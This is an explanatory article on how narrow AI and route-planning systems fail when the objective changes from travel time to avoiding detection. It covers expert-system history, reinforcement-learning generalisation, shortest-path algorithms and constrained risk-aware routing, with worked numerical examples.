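# How narrow AI fails when its objective changes: route planning and the risk of detection

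## What brittleness means and what kinds of change cause it

Brittleness, in artificial intelligence, is a sharp loss of usefulness when conditions leave the range that a system's builders had in mind. For example, suppose a dispatcher uses a program that is good at finding the fastest route through city traffic. One morning the dispatcher instead needs the route on which a vehicle is least likely to be seen. The start and destination are the same as yesterday, and the program returns the same ring road, which takes 10 minutes and carries a 60 per cent chance of being seen. A back road would take 13 minutes and carry a 10 per cent chance.

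This example is hypothetical. It is useful because only the standard for a good route changes. The map is still accurate, the traffic data are current, and the software has no bugs.

That standard is called the objective, which defines what a system should achieve as a quantity to minimise or maximise. The dispatcher's program minimises minutes. It is a narrow system, built or trained for a single task with a single way of scoring success. CNA, a US research organisation, observed in 2020 that narrow AI often performed at superhuman levels on well-defined tasks, but that the same programs performed poorly after a change as small as one extra row on a Go board.

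A routing product can contain two kinds of software, planners and policies. A planner searches for a route each time one is requested, using a map and a number attached to each road segment (the edge cost, here the minutes needed to drive it). A policy is a learned rule that maps a situation directly to an action without a new search, such as turning left at a particular junction given the destination and traffic. Policies usually come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical score for each step. The formula that produces the score is called the reward function. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. If the reward for each road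 segment is minus the minutes spent on it, the best policy drives the fastest routes.

Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, compared reinforcement learning with conventional optimisation for routing aircraft through defended airspace, which they class as a narrow application. The learned systems typically produced worse results but reacted faster. When a new threat appears, a trained system can revise its plan in seconds rather than minutes, whereas the optimiser treats the problem as static.

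### How the word came into use

Expert systems are programs that encode a specialist's knowledge, often as hand-written rules. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called them "brittle" in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). He meant that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and that they usually failed to detect their own limits.

His main example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. When used as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts in the field. Its variables covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. When a user entered the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after MYCIN was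 finished, the program returned "unrecognized response". This failure was crude, but the user could see it. MYCIN's failure on cholera was worse. When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy noted that the drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely have died long before the course ended.

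McCarthy attributed the cholera case to the program's lack of information about its own limitations. The case also looks much like the dispatcher's problem. MYCIN's rules were aimed at eliminating bacteria, while the physician's aim was to keep the patient alive. For most infections in MYCIN's domain, the same treatment serves both aims, so nobody needs to distinguish them. With cholera it does not, and MYCIN had no variable that could represent the patient's survival.

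Researchers disagreed about how to fix brittleness. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, blamed it on a lack of general knowledge. When people's specialist knowledge fails, they turn to increasingly general facts about the world or to analogies from distant fields, and the CYC project planned to spend a decade writing such knowledge into one large database. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, wanted programs that would find their own rules. He used the phrase "escaping brittleness" in the title of a 1986 chapter, and twenty years later he told Phil Husbands, in *An Interview with John Holland*, that interest in his methods grew quickly once people saw how brittle the standard expert systems were.

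Holland's alternative was the learning classifier system, which Bull and Kovacs describe in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*. Each rule has a condition and an action, written as strings of 0, 1 and a wildcard (#), so the condition 1#1 matches both 111 and 101. Rules that match the current input bid for control, and a rule bids more if it is more specific and if it has earned more in the past. The system takes the winning rule's action. Any reward from the environment goes to the rule that produced the action, and each winning rule passes its bid back to the rules that acted just before it, so rules that set up a later success also gain. A genetic algorithm copies the stronger rules, mutates and combines them, and replaces weaker rules with the offspring. Holland hoped this competition would produce a system that adapts to a continually changing environment without losing what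 it has already learned (Forrest and Mitchell, 2016). But Bull and Kovacs report that users found it difficult to get the behaviour he had envisaged from the full system, and interest waned until simpler versions appeared in the 1990s.

Holland's design has one clear advantage over MYCIN when the objective changes, because the new objective can be introduced through the reward. But each rule's strength depends on past reward. If the dispatcher's program worked this way and someone switched the reward from speed to staying unseen, the rules that favour the ring road would keep the strength they had gained under the old reward, and they would go on winning bids until enough new experience had weakened them.

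The definition in common use today comes from the researcher and former naval aviator Missy Cummings, who wrote in *The Surprising Brittleness of AI* (2020) that brittleness occurs when an algorithm "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". That covers the dispatcher, since "minutes are what matter" is an assumption. But nearly all her examples concern perception. Speech software that understands a New Yorker fails on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia. Any driver would recognise a lane marking partly covered by snow or a traffic sign partly hidden by a branch, but a car's vision system does not. Four stickers on a stop sign make an algorithm read it as a 45 mph speed limit. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which includes her definition, describes a US Air Force targeting test where the problem was also unfamiliar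 images.

*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) includes one example of a different kind. A driverless shuttle met a lorry that was slowly backing up. The lorry's driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have done, but the shuttle had no rule for the situation and could not reverse, so the two collided. The shuttle lacked a piece of social knowledge, but the aim of its trip stayed the same throughout.

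The emphasis on perception shapes the usual fix for brittleness. Cummings describes engineers who respond to each failure by collecting more examples of the condition that caused it, and she doubts that anyone can keep doing this indefinitely. This is at least the right kind of remedy for the half-hidden stop sign, but it is the wrong kind for the dispatcher, because another million recorded journeys would only improve the program's already good estimate of how many minutes the ring road takes.

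In the strict sense, a brittle system works well inside its bounds and breaks readily outside them. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, disputes that deep neural networks do either. Even inside their bounds, the best image classifiers of the time failed more than once in a hundred uses, which made them orders of magnitude more failure-prone than the systems that safety-critical industries typically certify. Outside those bounds, accuracy in his experiments declined smoothly as the inputs grew stranger, sometimes at a rate comparable to humans'.

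A change of objective can also be gradual, as the dispatcher's two roads show. Let $w$ be the number of extra minutes the dispatcher would accept to cut the chance of being seen by ten percentage points. With risk converted to minutes, the ring road totals $10 + 6w$ and the back road $13 + w$. The two are equal at $w = 0.6$. A dispatcher who would accept less than 36 extra seconds for that reduction should still take the ring road, so the old program is still right. Above that value, the program's choice is worse by $5w - 3$ minutes, which is 2 at $w = 1$ and 12 at $w = 3$. The loss therefore grows smoothly from zero, much as Lohn found with images. The failure feels abrupt because users rarely change $w$ gradually. They stop caring about one thing and start caring about another, which moves $w$ to the far end of the scale in a single step.

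### Three kinds of change

The formal description of a reinforcement-learning task helps distinguish different kinds of change. Besides states, actions and the reward function $R$, it includes a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For a vehicle, $T$ describes, for example, that a left turn at the church leads to the bridge.

Input shift occurs when a system meets situations that differ from those in its training but its objective stays the same. For example, the dispatcher's firm might open an office in a new city, where the junctions are new and rush hour falls at a different time. A good route is still a fast one. A planner needs a new map for the city, while a policy has to handle junctions that weren't in its training.

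The world can also start to behave differently, which changes $T$. If a bridge closes, for example, a left turn at a junction the program has handled many times may now end at a barrier. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2025) treats this as a separate problem, "dynamics generalisation". In one experiment, Jeen trained agents in simulations with mass and damping set to 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, then tested them at 1.0 times, which lies between the training values, and at 2.0 times, which lies beyond them.

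An objective shift changes $R$ but leaves the streets and turns the same. In this case, $R$ now accounts for being seen. Each road still leads to the same place and takes the same time, but the best route is different. Jeen calls coping with this kind of change "task generalisation".

Lohn makes a similar distinction for classifiers. Engineers call it domain adaptation when the inputs change but the outputs stay the same, as when they train a pedestrian detector on video-game footage and then use it on real streets, and transfer learning when the outputs change but the inputs stay the same. His distinction reasonably leaves out changes like the closed bridge, because the label a classifier gives one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, whereas a driver's turn determines the next junction.

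### Why success with new cities and closed bridges is weak evidence

The first two kinds of change are already difficult. A 2021 survey by Kirk and colleagues found that trained policies performed badly on even slightly adjusted versions of their environments. Much research has gone into making policies more robust, but a policy that can handle a new city and a closed bridge won't necessarily handle a new objective.

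The way researchers run these tests gives little support for that. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) is typical in that it varies gravity, friction and similar properties between tests but keeps the reward function fixed. *Explore-Go* (2024) varies only the starting state. Both designs are sensible for the questions they address. But a routing program that can only minimise minutes and one whose objective the user can replace would choose the same roads across fifty cities and a hundred bridge closures if the second were also set to minimise minutes. They would get the same marks, so the tests would not show whether the user can change the objective, which is what the dispatcher needs to do.

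A program that scores well on adapting to closures can even produce worse results than one that scores badly. Suppose the ring road closes and the next fastest route is the high street, which takes 11 minutes and carries an 80 per cent chance of being seen. The program that adapts well switches to the high street at once, while the other might end up by accident on the back road, the route the dispatcher wanted.

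Such tests still have some value here. Finding a way around a closed bridge shows that a program has a usable representation of how the streets connect, which a search for the least visible route also needs. The two objectives partly overlap, since a vehicle that spends less time on the road may give observers less time to notice it. But the tests don't show whether the representation can serve a new objective. To find out, a tester has to keep the city the same and change the scoring. Kirk and colleagues listed variation in the reward function among the settings that existing benchmarks had underexplored, and recommended that researchers build benchmarks that include it.

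An objective can itself be an input, so the line between input shift and objective shift depends on what the builders allowed to vary. *Explore-Go* uses a formalism in which a "context" attached to each task may alter the reward, the dynamics or what the agent observes. If the dispatcher's program took the weight $w$ as an input and were trained across many values of it, a user who changed $w$ would only be supplying an unusual input. The actual program doesn't take $w$ as an input, and its preference for speed is somewhere inside it, in a form that nobody expected to change.

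Where the objective is held differs from one system to another. The OECD's *What is AI?*, an intergovernmental note on defining AI systems, lists several possibilities. Developers may write the objective out explicitly, as they do for planning algorithms. It may be implicit in rules, as when a rule to stop at red lights serves safety and the law without mentioning either. It may be implicit in training data, in which case the engineers may not know what it is. Or the system may learn it gradually from its users' reactions. A routing product could combine several of these, with a formula that counts minutes, a hand-written preference for main roads and a component trained on the journeys of drivers who were in a hurry. Changing the formula would leave the other two as they were. So before anyone can say what it would take to give the dispatcher a different road, they need to know which part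 of the system holds the old objective.

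## How a routing system turns an objective into a route

A route planner represents the map as a graph, in which each junction is a node and each road segment is an edge with a weight. *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing* (Farhan and Koehler, 2026) calls a full set of these weights a "metric", which can be any rule that gives each edge a positive number. A route's weight is the sum of its edge weights, and the planner returns the route with the smallest sum.

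The dispatcher's program lists each road with its travel time in minutes, which the search uses to choose a route. Replacing those times with other values is enough to redirect the search, but a commercial routing product also has parts that produce the values, adjust them, precompute results from them and decide what the user may ask for.

### Running the search by hand

The standard search method is an algorithm Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. The invented map below has a depot D, a destination T and three junctions between them, and all traffic runs towards T. The ring road goes through A. The high street runs directly from B to T, and the back road goes from B to T through C. The "points" are a made-up score for how open each road is to view.

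| Road | Minutes | Points |
|---|---|---|
| D to A | 4 | 4 |
| A to T | 6 | 5 |
| D to B | 3 | 1 |
| B to T | 8 | 15 |
| B to C | 4 | 1 |
| C to T | 6 | 1 |

For each junction, the algorithm keeps a label with the lowest cost found so far for reaching it. D's label starts at 0 and the others at infinity. At each step, the algorithm takes the unfinished junction with the lowest label, makes that label final, and checks whether going through this junction gives any neighbour a lower label.

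To minimize minutes, the algorithm starts at D and labels A with 4 and B with 3. B's label is lower, so it becomes final, and going through B gives T a label of 11 and C a label of 7. A is next, at 4. Going through A reaches T in 10, so T's label drops from 11 to 10. C is next, at 7, but going through C would reach T in 13, so T's label stays at 10. T now has the lowest remaining label, so the search stops. Each label also records the previous junction, and tracing these back from T gives the ring road.

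Running the search on the points gives A a label of 4 and B a label of 1. B becomes final, which gives T a label of 16 and C a label of 2. C becomes final, and T's label drops to 3. That is the lowest remaining label, so the search stops before A becomes final and returns the back road.

The program is the same in both runs, and it only adds and compares the costs. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives the first algorithm to beat Dijkstra's time bound on sparse directed graphs. With $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, it needs time proportional to $m \log^{2/3} n$ rather than $m + n \log n$. It works in the "comparison-addition model", where adding and comparing are the only operations allowed on the costs. *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) speeds up the search on undirected graphs, again for any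 non-negative costs. So these newer methods, like Dijkstra's, work the same way whatever the costs represent.

The numbers can't be negative, because a label is only final if no later road can lower it. They also have to add up along a route. Raw probabilities of being seen don't add up this way, so a planner would first have to convert them into exposure.

### Travel times learned from past journeys

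A routing system needs estimates of travel time, and simple arithmetic produces poor ones. In *Travel Time Prediction from Sparse Open Data* (2026), a naive calculation gave times that were on average 21 per cent below Google's. A trained model's times were on average within 1 per cent of Google's, with a typical error of 8.4 per cent on a single trip.

*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She et al., 2021) describes the predictor that Google Maps had put into service. A graph neural network passes information along the connections of a graph, so congestion on one road can affect the forecast for the next. Google's network divides roads into segments of 50 to 100 metres and joins about 20 of them into a "supersegment". For each segment, it receives the length, road class, recent speeds in two-minute windows, and speeds from around the same time of day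 averaged over the past 17 weeks. It makes separate forecasts for now and for several times up to an hour ahead. To estimate the duration of a long trip, the system predicts when the vehicle will finish the first supersegment and uses the forecast for that time to estimate the travel time for the second.

The network learned by comparing its predictions with real vehicles' travel times, measured in seconds. In cities such as Sydney, it made over 40 per cent fewer badly wrong arrival-time predictions than the previous system.

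This network only estimates the travel time of a route that another system has proposed, and its estimate stays correct when the dispatcher stops caring about time. One could train the same graph network design to predict the chance of being seen, but the training would need a record of which past journeys someone saw, and a log of vehicle positions and times doesn't contain that. Later work has kept the same target. *PAtt* (2026), for example, uses attention, a method for giving more weight to the most relevant parts of the input, to find useful patterns in historical road speeds, but it still predicts arrival time.

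Learned travel times also depend on whose journeys the system learned from. *Beyond Heuristics and Commercial Navigation* (Abid, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared Google Maps estimates with ambulance trips in the Skåne region of Sweden. Emergency trips took about 54 per cent of the estimated time. Google's average error on them was 26.8 minutes, and assuming ambulances are 5 per cent faster than cars only reduced it to 24.5 minutes. A model trained on ambulance trips had an average error of 5.6 minutes.

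The comparison is imperfect. The trips took place in 2020 and 2021, while the Google estimates were for future dates with the same weekday and hour, and both used area names rather than exact addresses. But routine ambulance trips, which had the same mismatch, took 87 per cent of the estimated time, so much of the gap for emergencies probably comes from how ambulances drive. The objective here was still to estimate travel time, and data from a new set of journeys was enough to fix the problem, but the dispatcher needs a different quantity.

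### Preferences learned from drivers

Drivers consider more than travel time when they choose a route. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) found that the route with the shortest predicted time exactly matched only 39 per cent of recorded car trips in its worldwide data. Companies therefore add penalties for things that most drivers dislike, such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Penalties that engineers had set by hand raised the match to 43 per cent.

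The cost function that Bing Maps used in 2014 had more than 50 adjustable parameters for speeds, delays and turns. In *Navigation Made Personal* (2015), Delling, Goldberg and colleagues fitted these parameters to individual drivers, using 34,708 trips from 85 volunteers in the Washington state area. For each trip, their program computed the route that the current parameters would give and scored it by the share of the driver's GPS points that lay within 10 metres of it. The program then tried new values for one parameter at a time and kept those that raised the average score. When no single change helped, it changed several parameters at once or gave ten times the weight to trips it still matched poorly.

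The average score rose by 7.5 per cent, and the score for the driver who gained most rose by 49 per cent, from 0.479 to 0.713. The fitted parameters showed recognisable driver habits, such as preferring freeways or avoiding turns. But the method can only adjust properties that the cost function already contains, so if no parameter concerns being seen, more trips will not add one.

Barnes and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which takes observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. The program starts with a guess at the reward for each edge and predicts which routes drivers would take under that guess. It compares these with the routes they took, and raises the reward for whatever the real routes contain more of. The data covered two weeks of trips by people using Google's navigation, with 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation.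 The properties of each road included predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type.

The final model matched 50 per cent of car trips exactly. Barnes and colleagues report a relative gain of 15.9 per cent for cars and 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers over a baseline of travel time plus hand-set penalties, though they could test two-wheelers only in a smaller set of cities.

The invented map shows what such data can and can't teach about being seen. Suppose a driver's reward for a route is minus $a$ times its minutes minus $b$ times its points. A common assumption in this field is that drivers choose each route with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its total reward. The ring road has 10 minutes and 9 points, and the back road has 13 minutes and 3 points, so

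$$\ln\frac{P(\text{ring})}{P(\text{back})} = (13a + 3b) - (10a + 9b) = 3a - 6b.$$

If 95 per cent of the drivers who use one of these two roads take the ring road, the left side is about 2.94. This value fits both drivers who care only about time ($a = 0.98$, $b = 0$) and drivers who mind being seen but are in a great hurry ($a = 2.98$, $b = 1$). Barnes and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that many reward functions can produce the same routes.

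Data from more varied roads can determine $b$. Suppose two other roads take the same time and differ only in how open they are to view. If drivers split evenly between them, $b$ must be zero. So with enough data from drivers who never tried to avoid observers, the program will learn to give exposure no weight. This accurately describes those drivers but is useless to the dispatcher, whose $b$ is large.

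In practice, the learned rewards could even favor visible roads. The largest model in the Google study gives each road its own adjustable reward, 360 million numbers in all, and these can reflect any reason drivers have for using a road. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked one road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large bonus for it, which corrected the map's mistake. A popular and very visible ring road could earn a bonus in the same way, with no record of why. If an engineer then added a penalty for visibility, it would have to outweigh both that bonus and the time the road saves.

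Removing the learned preferences is easier than retraining them. Barnes and colleagues evaluate the reward once for every road and store the results in a database column, which an engineer can replace. Neural routing solvers produce routes directly, so they have no stored road rewards to replace.

### Shortcuts computed in advance

Dijkstra's algorithm takes about two seconds to answer one query on a map of Europe, which is too slow for a service with millions of users. Companies therefore do part of the work in advance, but with some methods the precomputed data works for only one set of road weights.

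The contraction hierarchy, a widely used method, ranks junctions by importance and removes them one at a time, starting with the least important. If the lowest-weight path between two neighbours of a removed junction ran through it, the program adds a shortcut edge with the same total weight. Later searches start from both ends of the trip and move only towards more important junctions, so they skip most of the map.

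Suppose the program prepares the invented map using minutes and removes C first. Going from B to T through C takes 10 minutes, while the high street takes 8, so the program adds no shortcut. This is correct for minutes, since no fastest route from B to T uses C. Now suppose an engineer replaces the minutes on the remaining roads with points. The search compares 9 points for the ring road with 16 for the high street and returns the ring road, the same route the dispatcher would have got before the change. The back road scores only 3, but the search can no longer find it.

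The safe course is to rebuild the hierarchy from the full map, but the time this takes depends on how routes are scored. In 2011, Delling, Goldberg and colleagues explained in *Customizable Route Planning* that the method works well for travel times because the fastest long routes tend to share the same major roads. An order of importance that suits one measure may fail for a very different one. When they raised the penalty for a U-turn from 1 second to 100, the preparation time for one version of the method rose from 14 minutes to more than 6 hours. They noted that other researchers had since tuned the method so that a similar change only doubled the time, but banning U-turns altogether still slowed it by a further factor of six. Avoiding observers might also be a difficult measure if it pushes traffic off the major roads.

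Delling and colleagues proposed customisable route planning, which processes the road layout separately from the costs. The first step divides the map into cells with as few roads as possible crossing between them. This step is slow, but it uses only the layout of the roads, so its result stays valid when the costs change. The second step uses a set of costs to find the lowest-cost way across each cell between every pair of boundary points. A search can then cross a distant cell without examining the roads inside it. In 2011, the second step took about 5 seconds for Europe. *Customizable Route Planning in Road Networks*, a later paper by Delling, Goldberg and colleagues, reduced this to less than one second and described the method as the core of the engine then running Bing Maps. The personalisation study used graphics processors to load a new cost function for North America in 70 milliseconds.

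Dibbelt, Strasser and Wagner, in *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (2014), made a similar separation for contraction hierarchies. When their program removes a junction, it connects all the remaining neighbours whether or not any current cost calls for it. It fills in the costs afterwards. If $u$ is the removed junction and $v$ and $w$ are two of its neighbours, the cost of the edge between them becomes

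$$\ell(v,w) = \min\{\ell(v,w),\ \ell(v,u) + \ell(u,w)\}.$$

On the invented map, the edge from B to T gets the smaller of 8 and 10 when the weights are minutes, and the smaller of 15 and 2 when they are points. With points, the search finds a route totaling 3 and unpacks it into the back road. The 2014 paper also proved that the values of the weights don't affect the time it takes to load new weights or answer a query.

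The survey *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (Bläsius, Buchhold and colleagues, 2025) collects timings for the European network. Its figures for the original contraction hierarchies and for customisable route planning come from earlier tests on a roughly comparable computer.

| Method | One-off work on the map | Loading travel times | Loading distances | Query (time / distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
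| Plain Dijkstra | none | none | none | 2,359 / 1,973 ms |
| Contraction hierarchies | none | 109 s | 726 s | 0.11 / 0.87 ms |
| Customisable route planning | 654 s | 1.05 s | 1.04 s | 1.65 / 1.91 ms |
| Customisable contraction hierarchies, basic | 367 s | 0.58 s | 0.58 s | 0.30 / 0.30 ms |
| Customisable contraction hierarchies, fully optimised | 367 s | 1.25 s | 1.25 s | 0.14 / 0.18 ms |

Buchhold and Wagner (2021) say in *Nearest-Neighbor Queries in Customizable Contraction Hierarchies and Applications* that companies already use both customisable methods. For a firm with one new measure and many journeys, loading the measure once is clearly worthwhile. Farhan and Koehler point out that this is no longer true when every query uses a different measure, because a search without precomputed data then usually takes less computation. The dispatcher could run such a search for a single journey,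 where a two-second wait would hardly matter. Precomputed shortcuts therefore do little to prevent a change of objective, provided someone remembers to rebuild or bypass them.

### What the user can ask for

The dispatcher may have no way to supply new costs. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* observes that navigation apps typically ask for a start, a destination and sometimes whether to avoid highways or tolls, but don't usually ask which cost the user wants to minimise. It suggests that someone might want a scenic route, for example, or one that avoids a relative's home. Once the preferences are known, the book notes, finding a route is again a search problem.

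Options such as "avoid highways" change which roads the program can use, but not the objective. On the invented map, if the ring road counts as a highway, ticking that box produces the high street, the most visible of the three routes. The dispatcher could force the back road by entering C as a stop, but would first have to work out that the route should go through C, which the program was meant to do.

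Many apps also offer alternative routes. *Deep Learning-Based Alternative Route Computation* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from Google that discards any candidate whose cost is more than 1.5 times that of the best route. If cost is measured in minutes, the 13-minute back road would pass this test, since the best route takes 10. An even quieter route that takes 16 minutes would be discarded, and the user would not see it.

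Users are offered so few choices because, according to Delling and colleagues, who had access to all of Bing's parameters, it would be unrealistic to show them the full set. Few people could say in numbers how a U-turn compares with a toll. That argument concerns dozens of settings at once, and it is a weaker objection to adding a single field for a firm that knows what it wants to avoid.

### What a new objective would take

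If the dispatcher's firm controlled the whole product and already had a good number for each road under the new objective, it could switch objectives quickly. The search would not need to change. A customisable planner could load the numbers in about a second, while an older contraction hierarchy would need a rebuild that might take minutes or hours. The firm could leave the learned preferences for later. Adding a field to the interface is ordinary programming work.

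Getting the number for each road is the slow part. Huang and Peng (2018), in *Eco-Routing based on a Data Driven Fuel Consumption Model*, changed the objective from time to fuel in Ann Arbor, Michigan. This took six months of driving data from 2,000 vehicles, a model of the slope of more than 1,100 kilometres of road, and simulation software to calculate the fuel for each trip. The new routes could save fuel but sometimes took longer, so Huang and Peng added a limit on travel time that kept most of the saving.

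Retraining the preferences would also require new data from drivers who chose their roads with the new objective in mind. Fuel was a fairly easy case because it depends on things a vehicle or map can record, such as speed and slope. But detection depends on an observer outside the vehicle, and neither the map nor the vehicle's log describes that person.

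## What detection risk needs that travel time does not supply

Suppose the dispatcher's firm knows, for every road segment $e$, the chance $p(e)$ that someone detects a vehicle driving along it. The planner still can't add these numbers up. Six segments with a risk of 0.1 each sum to 0.6, so a planner that adds the raw numbers would choose a single segment with a risk of 0.5 instead. But a vehicle gets past all six unseen with probability $0.9^6$, or 0.53, which leaves a detection chance of 0.47, so the six segments are safer.

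### A cost that adds up

Assume that detections on different segments are independent, so that what happens on one segment doesn't change the chances on another. The chance of driving a whole route $R$ unseen is then the product of the chances for its segments, and the chance of detection is

$$P(R) = 1 - \prod_{e \in R} \bigl(1 - p(e)\bigr).$$

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, which gives the planner something to add. The exposure of a segment is minus the natural logarithm of the chance of passing it undetected:

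$$x(e) = -\ln\bigl(1 - p(e)\bigr), \qquad \sum_{e \in R} x(e) = -\ln\bigl(1 - P(R)\bigr).$$

The route with the lowest total exposure is therefore the one with the lowest chance of detection. Exposure is never negative, so Dijkstra's algorithm works on it unchanged. Exposure nearly equals the probability of detection when the risk is small (0.0101 for a risk of 0.01), but it grows faster than the probability as the risk increases (2.30 for a risk of 0.9). A road where detection is certain has infinite exposure, which has the same effect as deleting the road.

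Other work uses the same conversion to find the route least likely to fail. Zhang and Modiano (2017), in *Robust Routing in Interdependent Networks*, note that the most reliable path through a communication network is a shortest path if the network's parts fail independently. Soares and Grilo (2025), in *ARGUS*, use the conversion to plan routes for unmanned military ground vehicles.

Here are three invented routes between the same two points, each with three segments.

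| Route | Minutes | Segment risks | Chance of detection | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.496 | 0.685 |
| B | 40 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.188 | 0.208 |
| C | 60 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.049 | 0.050 |

For A, the chance of passing unseen is $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.504$. The segment exposures are 0.223, 0.357 and 0.105, which sum to 0.685.

A firm that cares only about detection takes C. A firm that also cares about time needs an exchange rate $k$, the number of extra minutes it would accept to remove one unit of exposure. The planner then minimises minutes plus $k$ times exposure. A and B tie when $30 + 0.685k = 40 + 0.208k$, which gives a $k$ of about 21, and B and C tie at about 127. The planner therefore chooses A below 21, B between 21 and 127, and C above 127. To avoid a segment with a 1 per cent risk, the firm would accept about 13 extra seconds at $k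 = 21$ and about 77 at $k = 127$.

The weight $k$ differs from $V$, the number of extra minutes that the firm considers as bad as one detection. To account for $V$, the firm should minimize a route's minutes plus $V$ times its chance of detection. The best route then changes at $V$ values of about 32 and 144, instead of at $k$ values of 21 and 127. A firm that sets $V$ at 25 should therefore take A, but a planner with $k$ set to 25 returns B. The results differ because exposure counts every segment's risk in full, however likely it is that someone has already seen the vehicle. Exposure is close to the chance of detection only when all the risks are small, and A's risks are too large for that.

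### Setting a limit instead of a price

Few dispatchers could put a number on $k$. It is easier to ask for the fastest route with a detection chance of at most 0.2, which means an exposure of at most 0.223. Route A exceeds this limit and C is slower than B, so the answer is B. Any $k$ between 21 and 127 would have given the same result.

A suitable $k$ doesn't always exist. If we add a route D that takes 52 minutes with an exposure of 0.15 (a detection chance of 0.139) and lower the limit to 0.15, D becomes the fastest route allowed. But D ranks ahead of B only if $k$ is above 207, and ahead of C only if $k$ is below 80, so no value of $k$ selects it. A dispatcher who tried every value of $k$ would conclude that the choice was between 40 minutes and 60.

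Research on routing aircraft under threat often adds a limit to the problem. *Aircraft routing under the risk of detection* caps the length of the path, and *Learning-accelerated A* Search for Risk-aware Path Planning* (2024) looks for the minimum-weight path whose accumulated safety stays above a threshold. These limits make the problem harder because ordinary search relies on every part of a best route being itself a best route between its ends. *On Constrained and k Shortest Paths* (2024) gives a small example in which this fails once there is a limit.

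The same thing can happen with roads. Suppose two roads lead to a bridge, a quick one that takes 10 minutes with an exposure of 0.20 and a quiet one that takes 16 minutes with an exposure of 0.05. The only road onward adds 10 minutes and 0.10. If the limit on total exposure is 0.223, only the route using the quiet road qualifies, because its total is 0.15 and the other route's is 0.30. A search for the fastest route keeps only one label per junction, so it would keep the 10-minute label at the bridge and discard the quiet route.

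So the planner has to keep both routes, and the number it keeps can grow exponentially. If the quiet road adds 1 minute at the first choice, 2 at the second, 4 at the third and so on, and reduces exposure in the same proportion, then every combination of choices has a different total time, and none is both faster and less exposed than another. Ten choices give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large case.

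This hardness is mild, though. Carlyle, Royset and Wood (2007), in *Lagrangian Relaxation and Enumeration for Solving Constrained Shortest-Path Problems*, describe the problem as NP-complete "in the weak sense", so a method that builds up a table of partial answers works, but sometimes too slowly. If time comes in whole minutes and the limit is an hour, the table needs at most one partial route per junction for each minute. Soares and Grilo divide the time allowed into about 8,000 slices and keep only the least risky partial route for each junction and slice, which loses a little accuracy. On their largest test, with about 46,000 points and a time limit 50 per cent above the fastest possible time, their method took 22 seconds. One rival method took 50 seconds, and two others failed to finish within ten minutes.

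Carlyle and colleagues start from the exchange rate and then search for routes it misses. With the limit at 0.15, or 0.1625 in units of exposure, each route's score is its minutes plus 127 times the amount by which its exposure exceeds the limit. An exposure under the limit lowers the score, so no permitted route can score more than its minutes. B and C tie for the lowest score, 45.8, so no permitted route takes less than 45.8 minutes. C is permitted and takes 60 minutes. The program then lists every route that scores between 45.8 and 60, finds D, which scores 50.4, and returns it.

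Searches on real road networks usually run faster than the worst case. In benchmark results that Soares and Grilo collect, the best of four methods averaged 90 seconds on a US road network with 24 million junctions, while the other three needed more than 80 minutes. Ahmadi, Raith and Jalili (2025), in *Resource Constrained Pathfinding with A*, and Negative Weights*, report speeds up to a hundred times those of earlier methods on problems with several limits at once. Much of the work in such a search is comparing partial routes to the same junction. If one route is at least as good as another on every measure, the program can drop the other.

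A limit on each segment is easy to handle, because the planner only has to delete the segments that break it, but it is a poor substitute for a limit on the whole route. Soares and Grilo planned routes across about 30 square kilometres of a Portuguese military training area and reported results for both kinds of limit.

| Instruction to the planner | Time | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
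| Fastest route | 20 min | 0.00% |
| Fastest, with at most 0.5 risk in any map cell | 24 min | 0.04% |
| Safest within 30 minutes | 30 min | 2.29% |
| Safest within 40 minutes | 40 min | 12.06% |
| Safest route | 133 min | 36.27% |

The cell limit barely helped, since a route can obey it everywhere and still pass through a great many risky cells.

### When one segment affects another

The exposure formula assumes that detection on each segment is independent, which fails when a single observer watches two segments. Suppose one observer covers the first two segments of route B, is on duty 5 per cent of the time, and misses nothing while on duty. Each segment still has a risk of 0.05, but the observer is on duty for both or neither, so the pair together carries a risk of 0.05 rather than 0.0975. B's true chance of detection is 0.145, which meets the limit of 0.15. A planner that uses the formula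 nevertheless rejects B and sends the vehicle along D, which takes 12 minutes longer.

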